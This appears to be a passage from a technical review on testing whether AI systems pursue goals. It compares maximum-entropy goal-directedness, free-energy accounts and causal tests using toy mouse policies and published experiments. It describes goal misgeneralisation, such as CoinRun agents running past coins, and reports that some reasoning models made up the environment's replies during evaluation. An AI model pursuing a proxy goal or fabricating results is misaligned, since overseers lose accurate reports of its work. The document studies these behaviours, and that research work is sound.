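Realists, who think some systems really do have goals, can accept all this and reply that some descriptions are better than others. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, this is good evidence that it really is an agent. We can judge usefulness more easily by asking which descriptions correctly predict what happens when someone changes the system or its surroundings.

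*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Its flights so far fit the descriptions "wants to reach the customer, but has a false map" and "wants to leave pizzas on the highway" equally well. If an engineer corrects the map, the first description predicts that the drone will fly to the customer, and the second that it will keep flying to the highway. A reward function fitted to the drone's past flights predicts neither, because the drone has never flown with a correct map.

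Calling the file a map, and treating it as the drone's beliefs, is already part of a frame, as a relativist can object. But the engineer can edit the file whatever anyone calls it, and the name doesn't affect where the drone then lands. The frame is useful for predicting where that will be.

This reply doesn't settle every case. A mechanical mouse that loves cheese and trusts its nose behaves the same as one that hates cheese and distrusts its nose, whatever smells we present and whichever state we put it in, so no experiment on the machine as it stands can tell the two descriptions apart. We could add a camera and see whether the mouse approaches cheese it can see, but we would then be testing a different machine.

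## How free energy and maximum-entropy goal-directedness are related

A description fitted to one system's behaviour cannot fail to match it, so both the free-energy account and MEG need a safeguard against goals fitted in this way. They also share a formula, which shows where each needs the safeguard.

### One formula, two directions

The derivation that follows combines published definitions and does not come from a published paper. Take one decision with $k$ options, where $U(d)$ is the expected utility of option $d$. For any policy $\pi$, define

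$$F_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - H(\pi).$$

Physicists call an average energy minus an entropy a free energy, and here the energy is $-\beta U$. The softmax policy chooses option $d$ with probability $\pi_\beta(d) = e^{\beta U(d)}/Z_\beta$, where $Z_\beta = \sum_d e^{\beta U(d)}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $\log \pi_\beta(d) = \beta U(d) - \log Z_\beta$,

$$D[\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta] = -H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] + \log Z_\beta = F_\beta(\pi) + \log Z_\beta.$$

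$Z_\beta$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ agree. The softmax policy $\pi_\beta$ is therefore the only one that minimises $F_\beta$. Variational free energy is also a divergence plus another term, but that term is a surprisal instead of $-\log Z_\beta$.

For the mouse with a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, setting $\beta = \log 2$ gives $\log Z_\beta = 0.916$.

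| Chance of heading for the cheese | $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U]$ | Entropy | $F_\beta$ | $F_\beta + \log Z_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | 0.416 | 0.500 | −0.916 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.223 |

At this $\beta$, a mouse that always gets the cheese is as far from the minimum as one that flips a coin.

Someone designing an agent fixes $U$ and $\beta$ and looks for the policy with the lowest free energy. Active inference, the modelling approach built on the free energy principle, works in this direction. When it gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{EFE}}$, it minimises the same expression with expected free energy in place of $-\beta U$. MEG works in the other direction. The policy is already there, and the search is for the $\beta$ whose softmax policy comes closest to it:

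$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_\beta] + \log k = \big(\log k - H(\pi)\big) - \min_\beta D[\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta].$$

MEG is thus the policy's departure from randomness minus the part of that departure the goal cannot explain. It is 0.693 − 0.500 − 0 = 0.193 for the 0.8 mouse and 0.270 − 0.077 = 0.193 for the mouse with a bias to the right. For a constant utility function, the two terms cancel.

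In a sequential problem, each term becomes a sum over time steps of an average over states:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\log k - H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big] - \min_\beta \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\,D\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\beta,t}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big].$$

The model policies $\pi_{\beta,t}$ now come from soft value iteration. The averages run over the states that the real policy visits, so wrong predictions about other states don't count against the goal. The link with free energy still holds. Each step has its own $\log Z$, but these cancel between successive steps, leaving only the first. The total divergence is $-\beta$ times the expected total utility, minus the total entropy, plus the average of the first $\log Z$.

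### Where the preferences come from

If the utility function is the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities, $U(d) = \log \pi(d)$, then with $\beta = 1$ the softmax policy is $\pi$ itself, the divergence is zero, and the score is $\log k - H(\pi)$. This score measures only how non-random the policy is. A weighted coin that lands heads 80% of the time scores 0.193 for this "goal", the same as the mouse's score for cheese.

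This is the "do what I do" function again, and the entropy term makes it work for more policies. McGregor and colleagues proved that under expected utility alone, a policy that chooses at random is never the only optimal one. Under $F_\beta$, every policy, random or not, is the only optimum when the utility function is the logarithm of that policy's own probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this function by scoring goals over variables other than actions. But if the utility function is unknown, MEG still fits it to the behaviour, so a high score is informative only if the permitted utility functions would have fitted many other policies badly.

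The free-energy account can go wrong in the same way, with states in place of actions. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write an agent's preferences as a probability distribution $C$ over states. When the agent can observe the state fully, the expected free energy of a course of action is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, $D[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,C(s)]$. But the free energy principle, in the version that Da Costa sets out, takes a system's preferred states from its own steady state. Over a long run the system's states then follow $C$ because $C$ is a record of them, and the distance from preference is zero by construction. (It is briefly positive after a disturbance.)

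Suppose one system always stays in the first of two rooms, another divides its time equally between them, and a third always stays in the second room. If we infer each system's preferences from its own record, all three are at distance zero from their preferred distributions, so the formula can't be used to tell them apart. If we decide beforehand that the preferred distribution is 90% in the first room and 10% in the second, the first system is at a distance of 0.11, the second at 0.51 and the third at 2.30.

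*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent as reducing the divergence between the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables and a target distribution. Hafner and colleagues note that any system that has settled into a steady state trivially fits this description if its actual distribution is taken as the target. They count this generality as an advantage, since every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. The generality is reasonable in a framework for comparing designs of artificial agents, whose targets engineers choose, but a test of agency needs some systems to fail it.

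A free-energy test is therefore informative only when the preferences come from a source other than the behaviour being tested. An engineer may have specified them, an experimenter may have set the payoffs, or a researcher may have estimated them in one environment and then used them to predict behaviour in another. Friston and colleagues accept that observation can refute specific models based on the free-energy principle, and fixing the preferences is a large part of building such a model. Da Costa and colleagues suggest comparing how well reward maximisation and expected free energy explain human choices. The comparison could favour either one, provided that researchers cannot adjust the preferences in either model without limit.

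### Control as inference

The formula also appears in control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning that treats choosing an action as inferring probabilities. It adds a variable to the model for whether the agent acted "optimally", and sets the probability that it did to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. The agent then infers which action it probably took, given that it acted optimally.

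The mouse shows how this works. Adding a constant to the utilities changes nothing, so let them be 0 for cheese and −2 for no cheese. With $\beta = \log 2$ and $r = \beta U$, the probability of "optimal" is 1 with cheese and 1/4 without. If the mouse starts out equally likely to go either way, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{towards the cheese} \mid \text{optimal}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.8.$$

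The model policies in MEG are the ones that control as inference produces. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) breaks the objective of control as inference into parts, including the expected reward and the divergence of the agent's actions from a prior over actions. If the prior is uniform, these two parts add up to $F_\beta + \log k$ for a single decision. Another part measures how far the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions diverge from its model of the environment. Control as inference normally assumes that these beliefs match the model, which removes this part. Without that assumption, the agent reasons as if it could change the odds at will, and takes too many risks. For instance, it might buy a lottery ticket because, assuming everything goes well, the ticket will probably win.

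Active inference instead builds the goal into a biased model of the world, as with the simulated arm that wrote because of a false belief. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) says that active inference encodes goals "through priors", while control as inference encodes them "through conditioning". Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world separate from the goal, which makes it easier to ask whether a system is mistaken or has an unusual goal.

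The choice of where to put the goal also affects behaviour. Millidge and colleagues show that placing it in the prior over observations produces a term for expected information gain, which control as inference lacks. When they move the goal from the prior to the likelihood (the probability of an observation in a given state), the term disappears, and the result matches control as inference for an agent that can see the state.

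Hafner and colleagues derive both kinds of objective from one divergence by changing its target. If the target is the product of $e^{r}$, the environment's real dynamics and a prior over actions, the objective contains only expected reward and the randomness of actions, as in MEG's model policies. If the target instead links the agent's inputs to hidden states that the agent has to infer, the objective includes an information-gain term.

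### Variety and planning

Even when no states are hidden, the two objectives make different predictions because they favour different kinds of randomness. $F_\beta$ favours randomness in the agent's actions, while expected free energy favours randomness in the resulting states when $C(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$, where $R$ is the reward, as Da Costa and colleagues set it. In the limit of large $\beta$, minimising expected free energy selects the plan with the highest expected reward and, if several plans tie, the one with the most varied outcomes.

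In a simple example, a mouse chooses between two boxes. One always contains cheddar, the other contains brie or gouda with equal probability, and the mouse values all three cheeses equally. The policy with the lowest $F_\beta$ chooses each box half the time. The expected free energy (EFE) of the second box is lower by $\ln 2$, so a mouse that chooses in proportion to $e^{-\mathrm{EFE}}$ opens it two times out of three, and one that always minimises EFE opens it every time. If the target variable is the kind of cheese, then under MEG this last mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 and is assigned a preference for brie and gouda over cheddar, although it only prefers variety.

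Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\beta$, the standard form of active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not over several steps. It scores a first move by adding up $e^{-\mathrm{EFE}}$ over every plan that begins with it, including plans that the agent would later reject. Suppose two plans start by going left, with expected free energies of −3 and 0, and two start by going right, both with −2.5. The totals are 21.1 for left and 24.4 for right, so the agent goes right, although the best plan starts by going left. A recursive version, "sophisticated inference", assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, and in the same limit it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

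### Seeking information

The difference that matters most in practice is information seeking, but seeing a system look for information doesn't reveal which objective it has. As Wei (2024) stresses in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, an ideal reward maximiser also gathers information, because knowing more leads to better choices later. Wei treats the information-gain term as a partial substitute for this foresight. A standard active inference agent plans as if it would learn nothing along the way, and under conservative assumptions the information-gain term tightens a bound on how much reward it loses by doing so. A sophisticated inference agent already plans for what it will learn, so the term may distract it from its task.

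We can separate the objectives by offering the mouse information it can't use. The cheese is behind glass, out of reach, and is equally likely to be on the left or right. Sniffing reveals the side but lowers utility by 0.5. A reward maximiser doesn't sniff. If one unit of utility counts as one nat, the information adds 0.69 to the expected free energy objective, so a mouse that minimises expected free energy sniffs. Doubling every utility raises the loss from sniffing to 1, and the mouse stops. Wei gives the general rule that if we multiply the rewards by $\lambda$, information gain has a relative weight of $1/\lambda$. MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities.

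Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove that when observing doesn't change the hidden state, minimising the recursive form of expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, with information gain given a weight of exactly 1. They present this weight as a result of the theory that needs no tuning, but it is fixed only once someone has decided how many nats a unit of reward is worth. They use each task's rewards as they stand, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten would make their agent seek information less but wouldn't change how a pure reward maximiser behaves.

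They compared this agent with a planner that looks equally far ahead but optimizes only for reward. In Tiger, the agent can listen repeatedly before choosing one of two options. In the other tasks, it must also choose what to examine.

| Task | Reward only: success, reward | With information gain: success, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5%, 5.15 | 99.5%, 5.23 |
| Diagnosis, two tests for four conditions | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 |
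| Bandit, four options to inspect | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 |
| Inspection of eight components | 73.0%, −17.85 | 87.9%, −20.60 |

The curious agent and the reward-only planner do equally well when there is only one thing to listen to. In Diagnosis and Bandit, the curious agent succeeds more often and earns more. In the inspection task, it diagnoses more components correctly but earns less, which is consistent with Wei's warning about distraction. In a further test with mild penalties, it explores more than is worthwhile. Both agents look only a few steps ahead (two in Bandit and three in Diagnosis), so the reward-only planner misses some later benefits of information. An observer who sees a system inspect often can't tell from this alone whether it values information or plans further ahead.

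MEG does not work well for the mouse at the glass. If the target is whether the mouse eats, the mouse's choices have no effect on the target, so the goal explains none of its behaviour. A mouse that always sniffs therefore scores zero, even though its behaviour departs from randomness by 0.693. If the target is what the mouse smells, a utility function that favours any smell over none gives the maximum score, but it makes the mouse appear to like smells for their own sake. Replacing the glass with a clear pane through which the mouse can see the cheese would distinguish curiosity from a liking for smells. Sniffing would then provide no information, so a curious mouse would stop, while a mouse that likes smells would continue.

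## Four small policies put through each test

So far, each example has suited the test it illustrates. Applying all the tests to the same four policies makes it easier to see where the tests disagree.

A mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the left or right square, and the mouse sees which. It gives one command, "left" or "right", and the steering carries it to that side. The first policy is a two-row lookup table that copies the side of the cheese into the command. The second is a planner with a small model of where each command leads and where the cheese will be. It works out the result of both commands and gives the one that leads to the cheese. Experimenters can update this model by sending a message. The third policy always commands right, and the fourth flips a fair coin. All four are frozen. Training produced the first three, and the fourth is a network that nobody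 has trained yet.

The calculations below were done for this report using the published definitions. Only the score of 0.69 for a mouse that always gets its cheese also appears in MacDermott and colleagues' paper.

### Scores for cheese and for position

Suppose the cheese is on each side equally often. The table and the planner always get it, so their MEG for cheese is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the maximum for two options. The always-right policy and the coin-flipper get it half the time, which is no better than guessing, so both score 0.

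The always-right policy does better if the cheese favours the right. When the cheese is there in a share $q$ of the trials, the policy's score is

$$\ln 2 + q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which comes to 0.368 for $q = 0.9$, 0.637 for $q = 0.99$ and 0.693 for $q = 1$. In a training set where the cheese is always on the right, a policy that pays no attention to cheese therefore has a perfect score for pursuing it. The formula is also symmetric. If an evaluator moved all the cheese to the left, the score would again be 0.693, because the policy would now miss the cheese every time and MEG counts reliable failure like reliable success.

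We can also take the mouse's final position as the target. With the sides equally likely, only the always-right policy scores 0.693. The other three end up on each side half the time, so assuming a preference for a square doesn't help predict them. This test separates a cheese-seeker from a right-seeker only by their commands, because the steering is perfectly reliable and the final position always matches the command. Saying that the always-right policy wants to be on the right therefore adds nothing here to saying that it commands right.

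The table, the planner and the always-right policy all score 0.693 for both targets if the cheese is always on the right. Their behaviour doesn't distinguish the two goals, and neither does the training reward, since all three policies earn the maximum.

### Reversed steering

Now the experimenters swap the steering, so that "left" moves the mouse right and "right" moves it left, and send the controller a message about the change. The planner updates its model and swaps its commands. The table has no row for messages, so it continues to output the command for the side the cheese is on, and the mouse misses every time. The other two policies also behave as before.

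When the sides are equally likely, the table's MEG for cheese is still 0.693, the same as the planner's. The signed version, which is negative for a policy that does worse than chance, gives −0.693 for the table and 0.693 for the planner. It distinguishes the two only if the evaluator has named cheese as the goal beforehand.

We can avoid this problem without using the sign by reversing the steering in a random half of the trials, with a message each time, and requiring one utility function to fit all the trials. The table now gets the cheese in half the trials, so neither a preference for cheese nor an aversion to it predicts its behaviour, and it scores 0. The planner still scores 0.693. The always-right policy's score for position also drops to 0, because "right" now takes it to each side equally often. Its earlier score came from always giving the same command, not from any tendency to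 end up on a particular square.

MacDermott and colleagues leave running MEG on data from interventions to future work. It works in this small case if the changed condition makes up a large enough share of the trials. If the experimenters reverse the steering in only 1% of trials, the table still scores 0.637.

A table with four rows, one for each combination of side and message, would match the planner in every trial, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them. The experimenters could announce a change that the four rows don't cover, such as a dispenser that drops the cheese on the opposite square from where it appears, but an eight-row table would handle that too. Each further yes-or-no change doubles the number of rows. A table that covers every combination of ten such changes, counting the message as one, needs 2,048 rows, whereas the planner needs only one more entry in its model for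 each change. Coping with many new combinations is therefore evidence of planning, though no finite list of trials can rule out a table that happens to contain them all.

### The causal test on the policy and on its training

In the causal test, a policy's rule is the command it gives for each side the cheese can be on. Of the four policies' rules, the message about the steering changes only the planner's. This shows that the planner adapts, but does not yet show what goal it pursues.

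To find that out, the experimenters also need to change where the cheese drops. If they announce that it will land on the opposite square, the planner swaps its commands again. As with the mouse on ice, the arrow from the cheese to the rule is terminal and the arrow from the steering isn't, so the procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds one agent, the planner, with cheese as its goal. (This counts the message as part of the intervention, not as an ordinary input.)

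The goal the procedure finds depends on which variables the experimenters include. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent values, the procedure labels that variable's causes "utility" instead. If the model of the mouse had no variable for getting cheese, the procedure would identify position as the planner's goal. The same would happen if the planner could receive messages about the steering but not about the dispenser, because it would keep adapting to the steering even after the experimenters made cheese arrive regardless of position.

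Including the training process changes the result for the two trained policies that failed. Suppose training produced the always-right policy because the cheese was always on the right. If the dispenser had put the cheese on the left instead, training would have produced a policy that always commands left. The procedure therefore classifies the system as seeking cheese, even though the finished policy will walk away from any cheese on its left.

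### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call this outcome goal misgeneralisation. A trained policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

The best-known early demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A simulated mouse trained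 in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

The agent that runs to the end might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, but its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Reversing the mouse's steering similarly separates a policy that issues the command to move right from one that would find its way to the right-hand square.

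Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if an agent description predicts the policy's behaviour better than a device description. By this definition, a misgeneralising policy has a goal other than the intended one. They used the comparison devised by Orseau and colleagues in a small grid world, treating every reachable square as a possible goal. A policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, as high as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when its own starting point moved had a probability of 0.07.

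The causal test gives a different result for the frozen CoinRun agent. The agent was a feedforward network, which has no memory, so its policy would stay the same unless a change in its controls was visible on the screen.

Later work has concentrated on how varied training must be. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. When Langosco and colleagues made a similar change in the maze, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

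*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which training levels help distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a goal that leads to similar behaviour in most of training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For the mouse with three squares and the proxy "go right", a level with cheese on the right is non-distinguishing, while a level with cheese on the left is distinguishing.

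They prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can be nearly optimal in training. For example, if the cheese is on the left in 1% of trials, the always-right policy still gets 99% of the cheese, and a training run that stops within 1% of the best possible result could end with that policy. In their own maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the levels had cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

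As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on the levels where a policy has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible score on that level. The always-right policy has no regret when the cheese is on the right and the maximum regret when it is on the left, so an adversary that picks high-regret levels would keep putting the cheese on the left. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must do nearly as well as possible on every distribution of levels.

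In the corner task, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods found the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. But an adversary can't repeat a distinguishing level it never encounters, unless it can create one by editing levels. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible scores poorly.

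The causal test wouldn't detect any of this progress if it included training, because ordinary and regret-based training both adapt to where the reward is. Seeing the improvement requires testing the finished policy on levels that separate the two goals.

### What the boundary leaves out

All four policies pass the blanket test, as any frozen policy does by design. The mouse's observations and commands screen off each policy's internal states from the world.

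The boundary statistics do distinguish some of the policies. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the table's and the planner's commands reveal its side exactly, while the other two policies' commands reveal nothing about it. But as long as the steering stays normal, the table and the planner have the same behavioural statistics, so only their internals could distinguish them.

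A free-energy score with preferences fixed beforehand can also distinguish the planner from the table once the steering changes. If the preferred distribution is cheese in 90% of trials, the planner's divergence from it stays at 0.11 when the steering is reversed, while the table's rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The boundary is the same throughout, so this difference comes from the choice of preferences and the change in steering.

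Defenders of the free-energy view answer that what matters is the kind of model a system has inside its boundary. In the work on strange particles, Friston and colleagues look at how the inside is wired. The coin-flipper's internal noise keeps it from being a strange particle. But the table and the planner both qualify by their wiring, because neither receives a direct copy of its own commands.

A later proposal does better. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, draw a "bright line" between systems whose internal models include the consequences of their actions and systems whose models don't. They were responding to a dispute over neurons grown in a dish that had learned to play the video game Pong, which some researchers had called sentient. They distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

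- Reactive behaviour responds to stimuli without anticipating what an action will lead to. Their examples include thermostats and programs that choose actions from a lookup table.
- "Sentient" behaviour, in a narrow technical sense, rests on predictions of what each action would cause the system to sense. They suggest that insects may show it.
- Intentional behaviour also starts from a chosen end state and works backwards to the present, ruling out moves that lead to dead ends. They suggest that mammals may show it.

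On this scheme the two-row table and the always-right policy are both reactive. The planner is harder to place. It predicts the results of its commands, which should make it non-reactive. However, Friston and colleagues also count control methods as reactive if they pick the action whose expected result is closest to a preferred state, when there is no uncertainty about the current state. A planner that sees exactly where the cheese is comes close to that description. A mouse that had to sniff before choosing would be a clearer example of a non-reactive agent. The task takes only one move, so there are no steps to work backwards through from the goal.

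Even so, this is the right distinction to draw between a table and a planner, and it explains why only one of them copes with reversed steering. Applying it requires information about what is inside the policy, which the blanket doesn't provide.

### The results side by side

The MEG scores in the table assume the sides are equally likely unless stated otherwise, and "agent" means that the causal procedure finds an agent whose goal is cheese.

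| Test | Lookup table | Planner | Always right | Coin-flipper | What the test needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for cheese | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | The decision, the target and a way to run other policies in the environment |
| MEG for cheese, always on the right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | The same |
| MEG for final position | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | The same, with position as the target |
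| MEG for cheese, steering reversed | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | The same, and a way to change the steering and announce it |
| Signed MEG for cheese, steering reversed | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | The same, and which outcome counts as success |
| MEG for cheese, steering reversed in half the trials | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | A way to change the steering and announce it, and how often to do so |
| Causal test, frozen policy | No agent | Agent | No agent | No agent | The variables, their mechanisms, and a way to change each and announce it |
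| Causal test, training included | Agent | Agent | Agent | No agent (untrained) | The same, and how training would have gone in other environments |
| Markov blanket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where the boundary lies |
| Model includes consequences of action | No | Yes | No | No | What the policy's internal states represent |

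## What tests on trained networks have found

The four small policies were easy to judge because we could see how each one worked. Trained networks are harder to understand, so researchers have to study their behaviour, their responses to interventions and their internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on policies in the small CliffWorld grid. The studies below use other measures, but most are relevant to one of the formal criteria.

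### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigates grids. The model sees the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and makes one move at a time. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to full mazes with a single route between any two squares. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

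The main measure is per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lie on a shortest route. It falls as the grids get larger and the walls denser. In the runs that the researchers also used to study the model's internals, accuracy was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and 100% on open floors and 66.6% in full mazes. Accuracy also falls with distance from the goal, but once size and density are held fixed, distance matters mainly in the larger grids. The model's move probabilities also diverge further from those of an optimal policy as size, density and distance increase.

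A rough calculation shows what such figures mean for a predictive measure like MEG. On an open floor, two of the four moves are usually equally good, so an optimal policy that chooses evenly between them is more predictable than chance by $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$ nats per move. In a full maze only one move is best, so a perfect policy would reach 1.39 nats. A policy that picks the best move with probability 0.666, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three, would reach only 0.38. The goal in the prompt is the same in both cases, so the low figure probably reflects the model's difficulty finding the route. A measure of prediction alone can't distinguish this from a weaker pursuit of the goal.

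Other results support the idea that the goal square guides the model. The researchers found no statistically significant change in any measure when they reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. A policy that had only learned to go right, as the CoinRun agent may have, would do much worse on mirrored grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

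The model also went for useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The 75% figure is limited evidence, because about half of all random moves would also bring the model closer to the key, and fewer than 3% of its moves were wasted. Grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, gave clearer evidence. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs on these grids, and it reached the goal less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

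The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually help players advance in games. A utility function with a small bonus for keys might then predict the model's behavior better than the goal in the prompt does. The behavior could also be a habit that no sensible goal describes. Changing what the key does would help distinguish these explanations, for instance by making it end the run in failure and telling the model so.

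### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem of ability directly. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compare what it achieves with what it could achieve:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

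$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's expected return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the expected return of choosing at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the highest expected return possible for a policy with the system's level of ability. A system scores 1 if it gets the highest return its ability allows, even if that return is low. Unlike unsigned MEG, the measure usually gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

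In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%, so it needs several readings to get a good estimate. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well a model can measure by giving it a single block and asking only for the height. They then simulated a builder that makes errors as large as the model's and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest.

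With three blocks whose heights vary uniformly between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm in total and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16 cm and the model 15.6 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (15.6 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 0.6. Comparing the model with a perfect builder would give 0.48, because its measurement errors would also lower the score.

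In another task, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task had them build the towers while some actions went wrong and irrelevant text appeared, and a fourth had them do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

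Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also excluded models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

A model may score low because it made less effort, or because it couldn't combine skills that it has separately, which is itself a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues report that their measure differs from the decline in performance that comes with longer contexts, so context length is less likely to explain a failure to combine skills. The model might also be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, but the measure can't show this because it assumes what the goal is.

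Allowing for ability, which Rajcic and Søgaard suggest as a possible way to deal with the stone that supposedly craves cheese, doesn't work if we give the stone the options left, right and stay. A random mover would then get the cheese a third of the time, while the stone never gets it and never could. The stone's score is $(0 - \tfrac13)/(0 - \tfrac13) = 1$, so it counts as fully goal-directed. The formula must also require that the system's abilities allow it to do better than chance.

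### Using a goal that someone else supplies

A language model gets its goal in a prompt, mixed in with the rest of its input. Roboticists often use a simpler arrangement, a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as a separate input. Experimenters can then change the goal without changing anything else.

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, with policies that receive a direction and a distance to the goal. During training, one network learns to represent positions so that the distances between them reflect how easily the robot can get from one to the other. A second network, the actor, chooses the robot's movements using the direction and distance in this learned space rather than in physical space.

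Swaminathan and colleagues tested whether the actor uses the direction by freezing three trained policies and changing only that input. In a U-shaped maze, a wheeled robot reached its goal in 45.8% of cases with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. They tested each policy on 42 pairs of start and goal with four initial headings, so 0.2% is about one success in 504 cases. A direction of zero, one at right angles, and one towards the wrong goal also reduced success substantially.

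In another task, a robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the direction reduced its success rate from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot kept the skill of making contact and still touched the puck often.

These experiments show that the input affects what the policies do, but not that the policies pursue goals, because a very simple device would pass the same test. Suppose a mouse uses a two-row table that turns the instruction "left" into the command "left" and "right" into "right". Reversing the instruction makes it go to the wrong side every time. If we take the instruction and the final position as the target, the mouse gets the maximum MEG of 0.69.

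Pursuit is better supported when the same supplied goal leads to different actions in different circumstances, all of which serve that goal. The puck task provides some evidence of this. The experimenters kept the puck and target fixed and started the robot from four sides, so it had to approach differently each time. It made contact on the correct side in 55.1% of cases, compared with 43.7% for an ordinary goal-conditioned policy. In another maze experiment, they replaced the goal with a point halfway along the shortest route. The actor's movements stayed similar (an average cosine of 0.79, where 1 means the same direction), but they became unrelated to the original movements when the substitute point was equally far away but off the route.

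The actor would do worse on Kenton and colleagues' causal test. Like the CoinRun agent, it has no memory, so its policy would stay the same if an engineer swapped two of the robot's controls.

Whether using a supplied goal amounts to having one depends partly on what we count as the system. The actor together with its current input is directed at a particular place for as long as that input lasts. The actor alone has only a general ability to go where the input indicates, much as a taxi driver without a passenger has no destination. Both descriptions are useful for prediction. We can find out whether a robot will follow instructions by testing its response to the input, but to check for a goal left over from training, we have to look at behaviour that the instructions don't explain, such as the language model's detours to collect useless keys.

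### When training weakens the effect of the goal

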